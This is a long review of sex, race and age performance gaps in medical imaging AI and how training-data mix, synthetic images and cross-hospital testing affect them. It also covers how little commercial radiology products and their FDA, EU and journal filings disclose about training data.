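If the sex ratio of the training data were the only cause of a performance gap between men and women, a model should always do better on whichever sex supplied most of its training data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using the six findings that ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert both label. They trained models on datasets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

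The proportion of men and women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but in most cases changing it did not reverse which sex the models did better on, as had been expected. For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, models did better on men even when every training image was of a woman. In CheXpert, the pattern for pneumothorax was the opposite.

Anatomy is one plausible cause of the performance gap between the sexes. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that the shadow of a breast can hide an abnormality in the lung, which makes some women's radiographs harder for radiologists to read too. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping the lower two fifths off every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The favored sex also differed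 between the two datasets, which would be unexpected if the cause were purely anatomical.

They then tested pneumothorax models trained on each dataset on images from the other. All the models were trained on equal numbers of men and women. A large performance gap between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from ChestX-ray14, regardless of the training dataset. The gap must have depended heavily on the test images or their labels, and a different training mix would probably not have removed it.

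Chest drains may partly explain the gap in model performance between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in both datasets, models did worse on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax, than on other patients. If drains appear in a larger share of men's pneumothorax images than women's, a model that relies on drains will seem better at diagnosing pneumothorax in men.

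Weng and colleagues also suspected that some labels were wrong. Some patients in ChestX-ray14 have a single image and one has 184, so the researchers used one image per patient, choosing a positive one where they could. Models scored considerably better this way than when the researchers picked each patient's image at random. They took this as a sign that many images labelled negative show disease, for instance because a labelling program had misread "no change from previous" as a normal result. This is plausible, but the selection method could also explain the difference. When positive images are chosen first, all the negative images come from patients who never had a positive one. A random choice also includes negative images from patients who had the disease at some other time, and these may be harder to classify even when their labels are right.

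### Brain and prostate MRI

*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in the data used to train and tune models that detect Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. Each model's data came from 379 people, always with the same proportion of Alzheimer's patients. The researchers compared a neural network that took in the whole scan with a logistic regression, a weighted sum of four numbers: the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of two brain regions, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex.

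The share of women in the training data had no significant effect on the logistic regression, which also outperformed the neural network. A higher share of women improved the network's results for both women and men, but only on the harder task of predicting which people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's within five years. Three of the network's eight trends were significant, and none of those came from the easier task of telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

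Petersen and colleagues suggest that women's scans may be more useful training examples because the disease progresses differently in women. Women may be diagnosed when their brains show less damage, and may then decline faster. The earlier diagnosis could explain why women's scans help a model recognize subtle cases in either sex. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that models generally did better on women, since less damage should be harder to detect. The researchers did not test the explanation.

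Training on balanced data can also leave a performance gap between the sexes in brain MRI. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, cite *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, in which a network trained on equal numbers of each sex did markedly better on women. In their own experiment on skin images, performance gaps between the sexes mostly followed the sex ratio of the training data, but performance was always best for the youngest patients, whatever the ages in the training data.

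For race, the most carefully matched radiology experiment is also a very small one. Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, trained models to outline the prostate, a step in planning radiotherapy. They paired 32 Black patients with 32 white patients of similar age and prostate size, all scanned on the same type of machine at one London hospital trust. The clinician who drew the reference outlines did not know the patients' race. The researchers scored each model outline *A* against the reference outline *B* with the Dice coefficient:

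Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The Dice score is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Models trained only on white patients scored 0.02 higher on white patients than on Black patients. For every 25-percentage-point rise in the share of Black patients in the training data, the Dice score for Black patients rose by about 0.0055 and the gap narrowed by about 0.006. Scores for white patients hardly changed, and an even mix gave the best scores for both groups.

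Alqarni and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.02 gap would not be significant after correcting for the five mixes they tested. Each model had only 24 training patients, so a 25-point change in the mix meant swapping six people, and one or two unusual scans could considerably affect the result. When the team instead trained a model on 385 public scans, the median Dice score was 0.87 for Black patients and 0.85 for white patients, which was not a significant difference. Perhaps the larger and more varied dataset made the racial mix less important, but nobody can check this because the public datasets don't record race.

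### When the mix matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict which groups are sensitive to their share of the training data. They first trained a model on a random sample of patients, then retrained its classifier on 11 mixes of patients, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. On one task, detecting pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, a model retrained without any older patients did as well on older patients as one retrained only on older patients.

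A larger share of the retraining data did not reliably help the groups commonly expected to benefit, which were those that had been scarce in the original training data, those on which the original model had done badly, and those in which the disease was much rarer or more common. For example, patients with devices such as tubes or pacemakers made up less than 20% of the original MIMIC-CXR sample, but increasing their share of the retraining data brought no improvement.

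The difference in how the encoder represented the two groups did predict sensitivity. Alloula and colleagues measured this difference with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that an image's encoder output falls within any given set of values. It is 0 when the outputs have the same distribution in both groups and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. The researchers compared sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy, so that a difference in prevalence would not affect the result.

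Suppose the distance is at most ε in both comparisons. Any classifier's accuracy on one group is then within ε of its accuracy on all patients. It follows that two classifiers trained on different mixes can differ in their accuracy on group *a* by no more than

|Acc₁(*a*) − Acc₂(*a*)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their accuracies on all patients. If ε is 0.01 and the overall accuracies differ by half a percentage point, changing the mix can alter the group's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. This reasoning needs a measure of accuracy that gives sick and healthy patients equal weight, like the one in the experiments. With ordinary accuracy, a new mix that made the classifier call more images positive could help a group with a lot of disease and hurt one with little, even if ε were zero.

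The researchers then tried the idea on two large pretrained radiology models. Balancing the retraining data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray view or type of procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three percentage points. The encoders' representations differed much more between views than between men and women.

In most of these tests, though, the encoder had already been trained on images of both groups, so even the "0%" models had some exposure to the excluded group. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the mix of groups affected the models' training error measure up to ten times as much. This may be why Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained whole networks, found a clear effect of sex. Alloula and colleagues worry that people could use their findings as an excuse not to collect data from marginalized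 groups.

### Why the results differ

Larrazabal and colleagues showed by experiment that the mix of patients in the training data can cause a disparity. But a balanced mix doesn't guarantee equal performance, since the gap in pneumothorax detection persisted at every mix. The MIMIC-CXR models did just as well on older patients without being retrained on them, so balance isn't always necessary either.

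Part of the disagreement comes from sample size, because balancing a dataset outside an experiment usually changes its total size. Suppose an image of a man is half as useful as an image of a woman for training a model to read women's images, and the reverse is true for men's images. A dataset of 8,000 images of men and 2,000 of women is then as useful for reading women's images as 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000 images of women.

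| Training images | Worth to women | Worth to men |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 men, 2,000 women | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Discard men: 2,000 of each | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Same total: 5,000 of each | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Collect women: 8,000 of each | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Discarding men's images makes the two figures equal but halves the useful data for women. Researchers who balanced a dataset this way might find a smaller gap and a worse model for everyone. The race-balanced pretraining by Lotfinia and colleagues left the pattern of race differences unchanged, but it also shrank the dataset considerably, so it tested balance and size together. Counting an image from the other sex as half an image is also arbitrary. If it counted as a full image, the mix of men and women would not matter. In the harder brain MRI test, women's scans seem to have improved results for men more than men's own scans did.

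Patient groups also differ in their diseases and in how hospitals scan them, and each team handled this differently. Larrazabal and colleagues equalized the number of images of each disease, Weng and colleagues let disease rates differ between the sexes as they do in practice, and Alqarni and colleagues matched patients by age and prostate size. Changing a group's share of the patients therefore altered the training data differently in each study. Some differences in model performance would remain whatever the mix of patients, because, for example, dense breast tissue can hide a tumor on a mammogram.

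Worse labels for one group would make its extra images less useful and distort the test results. There is little evidence on whether this happens. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared how often radiologists disagreed with the majority reading of CheXpert images in each group, found similar rates, and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of bias. But radiologists can agree on a wrong answer, and this comparison would not reveal errors made by CheXpert's labelling program. The sample was also small, with 276 white cases and, if its racial mix matched the full dataset's, only about 25 Black cases.

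### Filling the gaps with synthetic images

Collecting thousands of new images from an underrepresented group is slow and expensive, so some teams generate them. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 68,000 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with text giving the patient's age, race, sex and the summary of the radiologist's report. They then used the reports to generate new images for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

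| Group | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 |
| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 |
| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 |

Training a disease model on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones gave the best results. This raised the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.661 to 0.726 on ChestX-ray14, compared with training on the real images alone. Mixing the two kinds of image gave no improvement on MIMIC-CXR. Training on synthetic images first also reduced the underdiagnosis gap between groups by 19.3%, so a gap of 10 percentage points would fall to about 8.

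It isn't clear that balance produced this reduction. The model was trained on more than eight times as many synthetic images as real ones, and none of the four training strategies the team compared used an equally large synthetic set with the original mix of patients. The team also used each report to request images for every race and sex, so the requested images had the same diseases in the same proportions in each group. This weakens any link between race and diagnosis in the training data, which may be as important as the extra images.

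Synthetic images also can't add information that the generator never learned. It learned to make all 97,903 images of Asian patients from a few thousand real ones at one hospital. The team kept an image only if other models' predictions matched the requested sex, race and age. Nearly all the rejected requests failed on race, so the check may have favored images with exaggerated racial features.

In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from another generator, with fairness improving by 80.0% for chest radiographs and 35.2% for brain MRI. They also gave some patients more weight while training the disease model, so the gains can't be attributed to the generated images alone. When experts were shown a real and a generated image and asked which better matched the features of a disease, they chose the generated one in 55% of comparisons for chest radiographs but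 only 25% for brain MRI.

### From one hospital to another

A correction that works on one dataset may not last when the model is used on data from elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* covers 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR with six methods. One method samples images from under-represented groups more often, and others discourage the encoder from representing the patient's group. Several methods worked within MIMIC-CXR. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart missed cases at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

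The researchers then tested the models on five other chest radiograph datasets. For each of 16 combinations of a label and a patient attribute, they calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, which means that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, three were weak, and the other eight were at least moderately positive.

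A gap changes when a move affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One model trained on CheXpert had nearly the same false positive rate for "no finding" in women and men when tested on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model missed disease more often in women than in men. Part of this change may come from the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each dataset. The "no finding" label applies to 10.0% of the images in CheXpert and 39.8% in MIMIC-CXR, and a threshold that suits one proportion may not suit the other.

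On average, choosing models whose encoders held the least information about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This finding is useful to a developer who can't get data from the next hospital, but it rests on averages over 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, so it can't guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital. Only one of the five external datasets, CheXpert, records race, so the race results all come from testing Boston models on Stanford data.

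## Commercial products and their regulatory files

Researchers can retrain their own models on a different mix of patients, but a hospital that buys a radiology product usually gets finished software without the training images. To judge how well the product might work on its own patients, the hospital has to rely on published tests, the company's documents and whatever a regulator makes public. Most of this material is about the patients the product was tested on, with very little about those whose images were used to train it.

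### Published tests of products on sale

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examines peer-reviewed tests of radiology products. The team searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and the Health AI Register, a database of products with a CE mark, which a company needs to sell a medical device in the European Union. They included studies that measured a commercial product's performance on patients in an external test and excluded studies of cost or workflow. The search, run on November 29, 2024, found 545 such studies, published since 2010, of 252 products from 142 manufacturers.

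These counts cover what authors reported about test data, so they would not show whether a product tested on equal numbers of men and women had been trained almost entirely on men.

| Attribute | Gave patient numbers by group | Gave performance by group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 392 of 545 | 83 | 77 |
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 9 | 8 |

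The row for sex excludes 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where a comparison of men and women would not make sense. For age, a study had to report the number of patients in at least two age bands. A mean age was not enough, which probably explains why so few studies qualified. Another 27 studies reported performance by age band but not the number of patients in each band, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, a sensitivity of 100% in patients over 80 is based on only three people.

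Of the 45 studies that gave race or ethnicity, 12 acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group. Only eight studies gave both patient numbers and performance by race, so readers could rarely check for differences between groups. At least three of the eight tested mammography products, on 1,099, 7,407 and 4,855 patients, according to a list in the supplement by Walston and colleagues. Walston and colleagues did not compare the results, so their review can't show whether products on sale do worse for any group.

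The published tests also concentrate on a few products. The 77 studies with both kinds of information cover 52 products, leaving 200 with no such study. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest radiograph product, had 34 studies, of which 16 gave performance for some group, about a fifth of all the studies that did so. Another 135 products had only one published test of any kind. Authors gave performance by group in 30% of chest radiograph studies, 16% of mammogram studies, 10% of CT studies and 8% of MRI studies.

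Later studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. The estimated odds rose by 3.9% per publication year (95% confidence interval −4.1% to +12.7%). Walston and colleagues write in their discussion that such reporting "has not become more common in recent years", a stronger claim than the interval supports. Over ten years, the interval would range from a fall in the odds of about a third to more than a tripling. Later studies were significantly more likely to report patient numbers, most clearly for age.

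The product's manufacturer sponsored 78 of the 458 studies that described their funding. Sponsorship also made no detectable difference to whether a study gave performance by group, with almost the same odds in both cases. The interval around this estimate is also wide, from about half the odds to nearly double. One author designed the work and did the search, which Walston and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the selection, but a few wrongly included or omitted studies would hardly change a figure as low as 77 out of 545.

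### How low one group's sensitivity could be

Most of these studies give only an overall figure, such as a sensitivity of 84%. Walston and colleagues calculated how badly a product could do for one group without changing that figure. Let *S* be the overall sensitivity, *G* the group's sensitivity, *R* the sensitivity for everybody else, and *x* the group's share of the patients. The overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

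*S* = *xG* + (1 − *x*)*R*

Solving for the group's sensitivity gives

*G* = [*S* − (1 − *x*)*R*] ÷ *x*

For a given overall figure, *G* is lowest when *R* is as high as it can be, which is 1. Substituting 1 for *R* gives the formula that Walston and colleagues use:

lowest *G* = 1 − (1 − *S*) ÷ *x*

The 64 sensitivity values collected for Lunit Insight CXR averaged 84%, and women made up an average of 47% of the patients. The formula gives a lowest possible sensitivity for women of 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or 66%. For example, suppose 47 women and 53 men have the disease and the product misses 16 cases. If all 16 are women, it finds 31 of the 47 women (66%) and all of the men.

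The example wrongly sets *x* to 47%, which is women's share of everyone tested. Sensitivity concerns only patients who have the disease, so *x* should be the group's share of those patients. The two shares can differ a lot. If women were 47% of the test patients but only 30% of those with the disease, the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as 47%. For specificity, which is the share of healthy patients that a product correctly calls negative, *x* should be the group's share of the healthy patients. A reader therefore needs the number of diseased and healthy patients in each group, but most studies in the first column of the table above do not provide all of these numbers.

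The bound falls quickly for small groups. Walston and colleagues worked it out for the typical racial and ethnic make-up of the datasets that recorded it:

| Group | Typical share | Lowest possible if overall is 85% | If overall is 90% | If overall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 0% | 29% | 64% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
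| Other | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bound is zero whenever the group's share is no larger than the share of cases the product misses. A product that misses 10% of cases could in principle miss every Black patient in a typical dataset, because just under 10% of the patients are Black.

No real product is likely to come near these limits, since it would have to be perfect for everybody outside the group. The limits show how little an overall figure rules out, but they are useless as estimates of actual performance. A gap of ten percentage points is more plausible and could still matter to patients. With women as 47% of the diseased patients and an overall sensitivity of 84%, a gap of that size to women's disadvantage would mean a sensitivity of about 79% for women and 89% for men.

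### How many patients a comparison needs

Giving results for each group helps only if the groups are large enough. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with products that detect tuberculosis on chest radiographs, because those studies usually give the prevalence of the disease and there is an accepted target, a sensitivity near 90%. The number of tuberculosis patients needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

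Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are two sensitivities the study should be able to tell apart, and *p* is their mean. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when the groups don't differ, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference when they do. This is a standard formula for comparing two proportions, although Walston and colleagues call it the Wilson confidence interval formula.

They set *p* at 0.90, *p*₁ at 0.95 and *p*₂ at 0.85, which gives

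*n* = (0.832 + 0.351)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 140

So a study needs about 140 men and 140 women with tuberculosis. If a tenth of the people tested have the disease, the study must test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One of the studies, at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa, had that prevalence but tested only 1,232 people. Walston and colleagues report 139 people with tuberculosis in the article and 132 in the supplement, while a prevalence of 10.0% would mean 123. All three numbers are less than half of the 280 required.

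By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to compare the sexes. Using each study's own reported sensitivity instead of the 90% target gives the same count, although one dataset leaves the list and another joins it. A large dataset can still include too few people with tuberculosis. One had 5,887 people, but only about 16 had the disease, a prevalence of about 0.3%. A dataset of 646 people, about half of whom had tuberculosis, came much closer to the requirement.

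Even a dataset that passes has only enough patients to detect a large difference. The calculation is based on distinguishing 95% from 85%, and distinguishing 92.5% from 87.5% would require about four times as many patients.

Walston and colleagues describe the 14 datasets as underpowered for a meta-analysis. This is too pessimistic, because a meta-analysis combines studies and is the usual remedy when each is too small. Ten studies tested CAD4TB, a tuberculosis product from Delft Imaging. Only six had enough patients of both sexes, but the other four could still contribute to a combined estimate if they reported the number of cases found and missed in each sex. Whether better tests of this kind could replace information about training data is a separate argument, mainly about small groups.

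### The FDA's public files

A company needs FDA authorization to sell a radiology AI product in the United States. Almost all companies use the 510(k) pathway, in which they show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence. Several teams have reviewed large numbers of these summaries, usually for AI devices across all of medicine. About three quarters of those devices are in radiology.

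*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the files of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, 531 of them in radiology. Lin and colleagues found demographic characteristics of the study population in 31 files (4.5%) and separate performance for at least one kind of patient group in 60 (8.7%). Among the latter, 49 gave performance by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. So at least 29 files gave performance by group but were not counted as reporting demographics.

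The abstract states that 53.3% of the devices lacked a "training sample size", but this figure most likely describes test data. The results section refers only to "sample sizes", and the median among devices that gave one was 300 participants, which is plausible for a test but very small for training an imaging model. The abstract also puts the number of devices without a size at 385, while the results section gives 368, which matches the percentage. Few large counts of disclosure about training data exist, but this one is unsuitable as evidence of how many companies disclose the size of their training sets.

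*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) covers almost the same devices, 692 approved between 1995 and 2023. It found race or ethnicity in 3.6% of the files, socioeconomic data in 0.9% and the ages of the study subjects in 18.4%. The figure for age seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found demographics in 4.5% of files. They probably counted mainly race and ethnicity, since they could calculate the share of minority patients for all 31 qualifying files.

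Reporting in these files has improved. Lin and colleagues found that the files reported performance by group for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 on. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the files gave race or ethnicity for 15.5% of the 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, about four times the figure for the earlier devices.

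This upward trend is compatible with the flat one that Walston and colleagues found in journals. A company writes its summary for a regulator, and in 2021 the FDA made recommendations on transparency and monitoring for bias. A journal article has to satisfy editors instead, and may come from a hospital testing a product it has already bought. The studies also measured change differently, since Lin and colleagues compared two periods and Walston and colleagues fitted a steady yearly change.

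#### Training images and their labels

None of those figures concerns training data. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, came closer to the subject by looking for the instructions companies gave to the people who labelled their images. They examined 98 radiology devices for detection, diagnosis or triage that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) pathway by October 2023. When a device's summary lacked detail, they searched the product's web page and any publications listed there.

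Youssef and colleagues found no labelling instructions for any of the 98 devices, and only one company gave access to its training data. Both are demanding tests, and a company could describe its training patients in detail without releasing its images. The study did not count how many companies gave such descriptions. Its results on the reference standard are more telling, because a sentence or two would have been enough. For 56 of the 98 devices, the summary did not explain how the presence of disease was decided. Another 27 summaries referred to experts without giving their qualifications, and only seven mentioned biopsy. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether the test labels share the errors of the training labels.

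Youssef and colleagues also traced each device back through its predicates. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, was cleared as equivalent to OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures. A device for detecting a pneumothorax had a fracture detector as its predicate. These pairings may satisfy the FDA's definition of equivalence, but a buyer can't learn anything about a product's training data from its predicate. Images of broken wrists would be useless for training a mammography model, so the two companies must have used different images from different patients.

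#### Clinical testing and reports after clearance

Most of the files include no clinical testing. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covers the files of 717 radiology devices authorized up to June 2024. Clinical testing appeared in 208 (29%), prospective testing in 33 (5%) and testing with a person using the device in 56 (8%). Many of the devices process or manage images without offering a diagnosis, so some of these gaps are less alarming. But a company that has not tested a product on patients can't report how well it performs for different groups of patients.

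Clinical trials add little information about subgroups. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, researchers linked FDA-cleared devices to registered trials. Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis, and race or ethnicity appeared in three, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*.

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries that emerge after clearance in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found nothing in them about the size, origin or representativeness of the training data. A hospital could report that a product missed fractures in older women, but an analyst could not tell from the report whether the training data had included too few older women.

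All these teams read public documents. The FDA does not have to publish everything a company submits, so its reviewers may have seen descriptions of training data that outsiders can't see.

### What companies in Europe disclose about training data

The most direct count of disclosure about training data comes from a small European study, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024). Fehr, Citro and colleagues examined all 14 radiology AI products then available with a CE mark in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class. In January 2023 they gathered what each company had made public on its website, in open-access papers with a company co-author, and in EUDAMED, the European Union's database of medical devices. They scored these documents against 55 questions.

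| Information about the training data | Products that disclosed at least some of it |
|---|---|
| Where it came from | 5 of 14 |
| Number of samples | 5 of 14 |
| When it was collected | 3 of 14 |
| Patients' demographic and clinical characteristics | 3 of 14 |
| How people labelled it | 3 of 14 |
| Makers of the scanners | 2 of 14 |
| Nothing at all | 7 of 14 |

Two of the five companies that disclosed where their data came from named the country but not the kind of hospital or clinic. Companies disclosed patient characteristics for three products: Vara (mammograms), Annalise Enterprise CXR (chest radiographs), and Virtual Nodule Clinic (lung nodules on CT).

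Published papers accounted for most of the difference in scores. The ten products with papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9% over all 55 questions, and the four without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. The official database, EUDAMED, contributed almost nothing. Only four of the 14 products had an entry, and none of the entries described how the company had developed or tested the product. Fehr and colleagues note that neither EUDAMED nor the FDA's database has a field for training data.

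This is partly due to European law. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable devices and those in class III, the highest risk class. Most AI products are neither, so outsiders can learn about a typical product's training data only if its maker chooses to publish the information.

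Fehr and colleagues probably missed some of the available information. One person did the scoring, spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, and left out paywalled papers. The researchers acknowledge that customers and regulators may get information that the public doesn't, and they defend the time limit as realistic because few people would spend hours looking. That may be true of patients, but a hospital about to buy the software would surely look for longer and could ask the company. The exact proportions shouldn't be applied to the whole market, because the study covered only 14 products, all from one risk class and one moment in early 2023.

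The details that companies did publish can be useful to buyers. In a paper on Transpara, the product's developers stated that Western populations were over-represented in the training data and suggested that this might explain why the product did less well in an Asian setting. A hospital in Seoul or Osaka would want to know this before buying. The explanation remains only a possibility, since nobody retrained the product on a different mix of patients to test it.

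Vara's developers compared its performance across screening sites, makers of mammography machines and levels of breast density, but not across ethnic groups. They warned that older women might be under-represented in their validation data, because they had excluded women without follow-up. They did not warn that the product was untested outside Germany. Fehr and colleagues found at least partial results by demographic group for five of the 14 products. They found limits on use that mentioned a patient group for even fewer. None of the companies covered age, sex and ethnicity together.

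It can also be unclear which version of a product a document describes. Companies update their software, sometimes by training it on new images, so a paper from 2019 might accurately describe training data that the company has since doubled or replaced. Fehr and colleagues could not tell whether the published information applied to the version then on sale.

Companies often treat training data as a trade secret. This is a reasonable ground for withholding the images, which are expensive to collect and label, but a much weaker one for withholding a table of patients' ages and sexes, because a competitor could do little with a figure such as the percentage of patients who were women (58%, for example).

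### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the most relevant document is a draft guidance that the FDA announced in January 2025, "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations". Once final, it will provide non-binding recommendations on what a company should include when it applies to sell an AI device, and how to document the device's design and development.

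The FDA has been slow to publish the final version. In one of its yearly plans, the agency placed it on the B-list, for guidance it intends to publish if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which suggests that the draft was still not final.

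The FDA already accepts in principle that a description of a device should cover its training data. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, an account of an FDA workshop, includes the sources and demographics of development and testing data in its working definition of what a company should communicate. Participants broadly agreed with this definition, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything, and Fehr and colleagues found no legal duty in the United States to give such information to the public.

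The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a company describes future modifications, such as retraining on additional images, when it first applies, so that it can make them later without a new application. About one in six of the AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 had such a plan in its public summary. For these products, a description of the training data would need a date and a version number to stay useful.

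The European Union has gone further by regulating the data itself. Article 10 of its AI Act requires the datasets behind a high-risk system to be representative and sufficiently complete for the system's intended purpose, as *Navigating uncharted waters* explains in a discussion of radiology.

The obligation is hard to test. The same article raises the question of how anyone could show, with numbers and with confidence, that a dataset represents a particular population. A company's dataset might match the age and sex of patients across the European Union but contain no images from portable machines, or it might cover every kind of machine but include too few patients with a rare disease. A regulator could reasonably accept either dataset for one intended use and reject it for another.

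Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give customers instructions that cover the system's purpose, performance and known limitations. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, suggests that companies meet this requirement with a model card (a short standard description of a model) that includes the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. A company might still argue that it had explained a product's limitations adequately without these patient details.

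Neither article applied to radiology products in late 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices that an outside body has to assess, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Until the articles apply, the main law is the older regulation on medical devices. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 review, includes proposals to amend that regulation to specify what companies must tell users about training and validation data, and to publish more through EUDAMED. Publishing more would matter most to independent researchers, because instructions under Article 13 go to the hospitals that use a product, and a hospital has no duty to pass them on.

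## What reporting guidelines ask about training data

Research papers are the other main place where outsiders can learn what went into a model, and three reporting guidelines apply directly to radiology AI. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024) revises a 2020 checklist for imaging research and now has 44 items. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that estimate the chance of a diagnosis or a future outcome from images or other data, and has 27 items with 52 parts. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts STARD, the older guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, and has 40 items, 14 of them new.

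Each team chose its items through a Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft items over several rounds and the organizers revise the wording between rounds. CLAIM's two rounds had 72 voters, 200 people completed TRIPOD+AI's second round, and Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people. Unlike the AI Act, these guidelines are not legally binding, but a journal or funder can require their use.

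### Accuracy studies and development studies

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers apply a finished test to a group of patients, use a reference standard to decide who has the disease, and count how often the test and the standard agree. For a blood test, readers need to know about the patients and the reference standard, but usually not how the test was developed. A development study describes how a team built a model, so its readers need to know about the training data.

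Suppose a company trains a fracture detector on radiographs from three hospitals and publishes a development study. Another hospital later buys the product, tests it on 500 of its own patients, and publishes an accuracy study. The hospital's researchers can describe those patients in detail, but they know only what the company has told them about the training data.

The protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, recommends STARD-AI for studies that mainly measure accuracy. It suggests that TRIPOD's AI version may suit studies that mainly develop, validate or update a model that gives each patient a probability. Many radiology papers both train a model and measure its accuracy, so their authors could reasonably use either guideline. CLAIM covers both kinds of study. Collins and colleagues mark each TRIPOD+AI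 item as applying to development (D), evaluation (E) or both (D;E), and nearly all the items about data apply to both.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes a new item, 15b, on how developers made the test, "including any training, validation, testing and external evaluation", with sample sizes "when applicable". The researchers at the hospital that bought the fracture detector would have to write something about its development under this item.

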